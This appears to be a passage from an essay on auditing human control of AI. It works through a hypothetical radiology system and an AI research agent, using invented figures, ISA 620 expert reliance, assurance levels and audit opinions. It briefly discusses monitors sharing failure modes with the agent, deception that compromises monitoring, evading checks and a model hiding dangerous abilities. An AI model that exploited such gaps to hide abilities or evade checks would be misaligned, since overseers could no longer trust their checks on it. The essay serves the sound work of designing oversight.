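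The auditor starts by turning "effective human control" into four claims that a test could refute. No law sets the pass marks, so she agrees on them with the regulator. She writes them down before she sees any results, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies. Otherwise it would be tempting to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result.

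| Claim (all figures invented) | Test and sample | Pass mark | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists detect wrong labels | Last year's 10,000 scans, and a test session with 800 old scans from other hospitals | At least 60% caught, false alarms below 10% | Last year: 66% and 5%. Test session: 78% and 6% | Supported for errors that come to light within a year |
| They understand the system's limits | Interviews with all 12 radiologists, without AI, on six limits in the manual | Ten can explain at least five limits | Eleven can | Supported for limits in the manual |
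| Their overrides do more good than harm | Last year's 10,000 scans | Fewer errors after review than before | 300 before, 587 after | Refuted |
| They can stop the system | Three unannounced drills, one at night | Labels stop within ten minutes, and somebody reads every urgent scan within an hour | Labels stopped within seven minutes, but at night one scan waited 95 minutes | The switch worked, but night cover was too thin |

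The scan that waited 95 minutes was an old one the auditor had added to the queue, and a spare radiologist looked after the real patients. Three drills are too few to show that the switch is reliable, but one failure is enough to show a problem with night cover.

The auditor also found a problem that the pass mark doesn't cover. Last year's error records showed that the system had been wrong on 60 of 400 scans of patients with earlier lung surgery. The manual doesn't mention this, and the interviews showed that only three of the 12 radiologists knew about it (these figures are also invented).

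### When review adds errors

The imaginary radiologists corrected 198 of the system's 300 errors. That 66% catch rate is respectable compared with the French mammography study, where second readers caught 48% of wrong first readings. But the radiologists also changed 485 of the system's 9,700 correct labels to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.1%, which is better than the radiologists alone but worse than the system alone. With these rates, their overrides would improve accuracy only if the system were wrong more than about 7% of the time.

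Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose the radiologists found 12 cancers that the system had missed and dismissed 9 that it had found. Their review then led to three more cancers being caught but 290 more false alarms, so it was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least about 97 times as bad as a false alarm. Reasonable people will disagree about that ratio, so the auditor should report both counts and let the regulator decide.

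The hospital has several ways to change the result:

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Errors corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 300 | 97.0% |
| Present arrangement | 198 | 485 | 587 | 94.1% |
| Only overrides the radiologist is certain of | 75 | 31 | 256 | 97.4% |
| A chest specialist must confirm each override | 158 | 97 | 239 | 97.6% |
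| Overrides only after earlier lung surgery | 42 | 17 | 275 | 97.3% |

If radiologists override only when they are certain, accuracy improves, but they correct only 25% of the system's errors. The hospital could ask them to note weaker doubts without changing the label. That would keep the detection figure at 66%, but the notes would help patients only if somebody acted on them.

The second reader in the table is a specialist who confirms 80% of the correct overrides and 20% of the wrong ones, and has to read 683 out of 10,000 scans. This arrangement seems the best of the five if the hospital can find a specialist, because it leaves the fewest errors and still has a person look at every scan.

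The hospital could also ask the regulator to narrow the legal duty, which the hospital can't do on its own authority. Radiologists would check labels one by one only where the system is weak, as it is after lung surgery, and would otherwise look for trends over weeks or months. Gaube and colleagues call this search for trends systemic oversight, and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. The narrower duty would save a lot of work, but the hospital would take longer to notice any new weakness in the system.

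### Test-day behaviour and software updates

The radiologists caught 78% of errors in the test session but only 66% in ordinary work. They may have checked more carefully because they knew somebody was watching, or the test errors, which came from other hospitals, may have been easier to catch. To find out which, the auditor could put some of last year's errors into another test session and give them to radiologists who hadn't read those scans. If they caught 78% of these as well, the test probably made them more careful. Until she knows, she should base her conclusion on the 66%.

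A pass mark can also change how people behave. If the hospital paid a bonus for a high catch rate, radiologists could earn it by overriding more labels. Their false alarm rate could rise from 5% to 9% and they could still pass the detection test, even though they would override 873 correct labels a year instead of 485. The override test would reveal these errors, which is a good reason not to certify detection by itself.

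Developers can learn to pass tests too. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's results on those with its results on the others. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work on particular questions. The auditor could adopt both practices by using some of her scans only once and by not telling the hospital which errors its staff missed.

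Suppose the hospital appoints the specialist and then installs a new version of the system that makes half as many errors, 150 in 10,000 scans. If the readers' rates stay the same, they correct about 79 errors and wrongly change about 98 correct labels. Their review now raises total errors from 150 to about 170, even though the same arrangement solved the problem with the old version.

An audit opinion should therefore lapse when the system changes materially. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that a material change automatically downgrade the certificate until somebody has reviewed it. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. For the hospital, retesting detection and overrides with every new version would be enough.

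The hospital can retest by running the new version on last year's scans, whose outcomes it already knows, instead of waiting a year for new diagnoses. It can also have radiologists review a sample of the labels. The retest works only if the developer hasn't trained the new version on those scans.

### The same claims for a research agent

Now suppose an AI company uses an agent to do safety research. The agent proposes experiments, runs them and writes conclusions, such as that a new model isn't hiding dangerous abilities. Unlike a suspected cancer, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out, such a conclusion has no test that will ever settle whether it was right.

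| Claim | What the auditor can still do | Can she test the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The team detects the agent's errors | Plant errors and count how many the team finds | Only for planted errors |
| The team understands the work | Question the team without AI | Yes, while she can follow the answers |
| Overrides do more good than harm | Count the overrides | No |
| The team can stop the agent | Run a shutdown drill | Yes |

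The override claim is affected most. If the team rejects 8 of the agent's 100 conclusions (invented figures), nobody knows whether those eight were wrong. Planted errors would let the auditor calculate a break-even error rate for the agent, but she doesn't know the agent's real error rate, so she can't tell whether it is above or below the break-even rate.

She could ask the company to repeat a random sample of the experiments behind rejected conclusions. That would expose fabricated or unlucky results, but it wouldn't show whether the experiments were a good way to detect hidden abilities, which is the kind of judgement the company needs people to check.

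### Borrowing an expert

Auditors of company accounts face a milder form of this problem all the time. Few accountants can estimate how much oil lies under a field, but an oil company's accounts depend on that figure. An international standard, ISA 620, sets rules for relying on somebody who can. In the British edition, FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019), which the regulator updated in September 2025, the auditor must:

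- assess the expert's competence, objectivity and capability, which includes having enough time and resources for the job
- learn enough about the field to set the task and judge the result
- check that the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence
- check the methods and assumptions, and the data behind them
- arrange further work if the expert's work is inadequate

The auditor is solely responsible for her opinion, but she doesn't have to be able to do the expert's job. She can repeat some of the calculations, compare the findings with published data or consult a second expert. If she still can't resolve a doubt, she may have to modify her opinion.

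IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, has banned auditors from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capability, or whose objectivity is too doubtful. The ban applies to audits of accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the old text only implied this ban, and the board wanted auditors to apply it consistently. Ethical rules may also forbid using an expert whose competence the auditor is *unable to determine*, which matters a great deal for AI.

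ISA 620 covers company accounts, but its approach suits the hospital well. The auditor can hire a radiologist from elsewhere to review the test scans and use biopsy results to settle disputes. For the research agent, there may be no human expert who is good enough, so she might turn to another AI model. In the related field of language model testing, another language model often does the scoring already when there are no human scorers, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

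But the auditor then has to check the AI expert's competence, and she can't do that by redoing its work. High scores on questions with known answers don't establish that it can judge research when the answers are unknown, and a second AI expert would need checking too. The expert's objectivity is also in doubt if it is another copy of the research agent. Under ISA 620, there may be no adequate safeguard when an expert played a significant role in preparing the material under audit, and using a copy of the agent that prepared it is close to that situation.

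Even a different model may make the same mistakes, particularly if both come from the same base model. Bauer expresses the chance of establishing that an AI system has failed as

*θ*₀ × (1 − *ξκ*)

where *θ*₀ is the chance if the checker shares none of the system's errors, *ξ* is how far the two rely on the same base model (from 0 to 1), and *κ* is the share of errors that such models have in common. Suppose the research agent is wrong in 5% of its conclusions and an unrelated checker would find 90% of those errors. Then 0.5% of conclusions would contain an error that nobody found. If the checker uses the same base model and half the errors are common to both, it finds only 45%, and the figure rises to 2.75%. (All these inputs are invented.)

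The auditor can estimate the overlap by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. This estimate requires care because unrelated models can also both get hard questions wrong. No one knows whether the overlap is the same for open research questions.

An AI expert is still worth using to find problems. If it reports that an experiment tested the wrong version of a model, a person can confirm this from the records. A finding by the AI that the work is sound is much weaker evidence. The auditor should also say when she has relied on the AI. ISA 620 generally forbids auditors to mention an expert in an unmodified opinion, so that readers don't think the auditor is sharing the responsibility. If audits of human control copied that rule, a reader might never learn that an AI model had made the central judgement.

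### Access and independence

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on what the company lets her see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
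| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to the model, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems in systems she didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; every model, process and decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

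In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately, and they expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest might become possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

An audit of the research team would need at least AAL-2, because the auditor has to question staff and inspect records of what they rejected. AAL-3 would help her confirm that the company had told her about all its agents. Better access reduces the risk that the company deceives her, but even AAL-4 wouldn't let her judge whether the agent's conclusions were right, because nobody can assess that work.

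AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum requirements for outside testers' independence, access and openness. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, gives examples of how it complies. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, discloses its funding, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and controls its own analysis. Developers can have confidential information removed from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

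AEF-1 is a reasonable minimum for testing a model, but it isn't enough for auditing human control because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it doesn't require access to the development process or the people involved. Under AEF-1 alone, the auditor could test the research agent without meeting its overseers.

Auditors find it difficult to stay independent when there are few companies to audit. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below that. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that people wait before moving between the auditor and the company. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

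Developers also decide who may examine their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to earlier research summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests settling access rights in a contract before the work begins and rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to the company. However, a new evaluator may need months to learn how the company works.

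### Which opinion to give

Financial auditors can give four kinds of opinion, and all four would be useful here. An *unmodified*, or unqualified, opinion means the evidence supports the claim. A *qualified* opinion means the evidence supports the claim "except for" a stated fault or gap in the evidence. An *adverse* opinion means the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the claim is wrong in a way that affects the whole. A *disclaimer* means the auditor has too little evidence to reach any opinion, and what she couldn't check might affect the whole.

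The choice depends on whether the auditor judges a problem to be material and whether they judge it to be pervasive. A problem is material if it could matter to somebody relying on the opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish edition of the standard on modified opinions, defines a problem as pervasive if it isn't confined to specific parts of the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of them, or concerns disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding. According to CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, a problem that is material but not pervasive leads to a qualified opinion, and one that is both leads to an adverse opinion or a disclaimer.

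| Claim | Opinion that fits |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff can explain the limits listed in the system's manual | Unmodified |
| The hospital meets all four of the listed claims | Qualified, except for overrides and night cover |
| Radiologists' review makes the hospital's scan results more accurate | Adverse |
| The research team catches and corrects the agent's errors | Disclaimer |

The second row is debatable. Every scan goes through review, and patients would probably take "effective human control" to mean that review improves the results. If the hospital made only that claim, an adverse opinion would fit better than a qualified one. Listing the claims separately lets the hospital present a fundamental failure as one exception among four, so the auditor should give a separate opinion on each claim.

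A hospital could also get an unmodified opinion by claiming very little, such as that a radiologist approves every label, which is true but shows almost nothing about control. The exact claim should therefore appear next to the opinion wherever anyone quotes it. Brundage and colleagues would also have the report state its assurance level and list anything left out and why, including any refusal of access.

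They recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. This is sensible, but the inference shouldn't automatically lead to an adverse opinion, because a refusal is suspicious but doesn't prove that people have lost control. If the missing evidence is important enough, a disclaimer of opinion is more accurate, and a regulator can still treat it as a failure to comply.

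### A promise to pay

Suppose the hospital hires an outside firm to provide the specialist. As Bauer proposes, the firm could promise to pay if its readers fail. The promise would be evidence of the readers' skill, because it would cost a firm with poor readers more than a firm with good ones.

The promise has to be large enough to make up for the failures that nobody can establish. In Bauer's model, the payment must be at least

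*v* / *θ*

where *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the chance of establishing the failure. If £10,000 is at stake and the hospital could establish 90% of failures, the firm must promise about £11,100. At 45%, the figure is about £22,200. (The amounts are invented.) The firm must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise. If courts award only the actual loss of £10,000, the promise is too small to distinguish good firms from bad ones.

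Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce more than that. The model also uses chosen values instead of measured ones. The Lean proof assistant has checked part of the model's mathematics, but that is no evidence that firms or courts behave as the model assumes.

Bauer also declares a business interest in the compliance consultancy and in a practical book that draws on this research. An auditor should want evidence from somebody with less to gain before relying heavily on the argument, though the interest doesn't make it wrong. A firm may also sincerely overestimate its readers, or add the expected payouts to its price. For the hospital, the contract is a useful supplement to the test results.

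Such a promise would help little with the research agent. If the company could establish only 1% of the failures in oversight, a firm would have to promise £1 million for every £10,000 at stake. If the company could establish none of them, no promise would be large enough.
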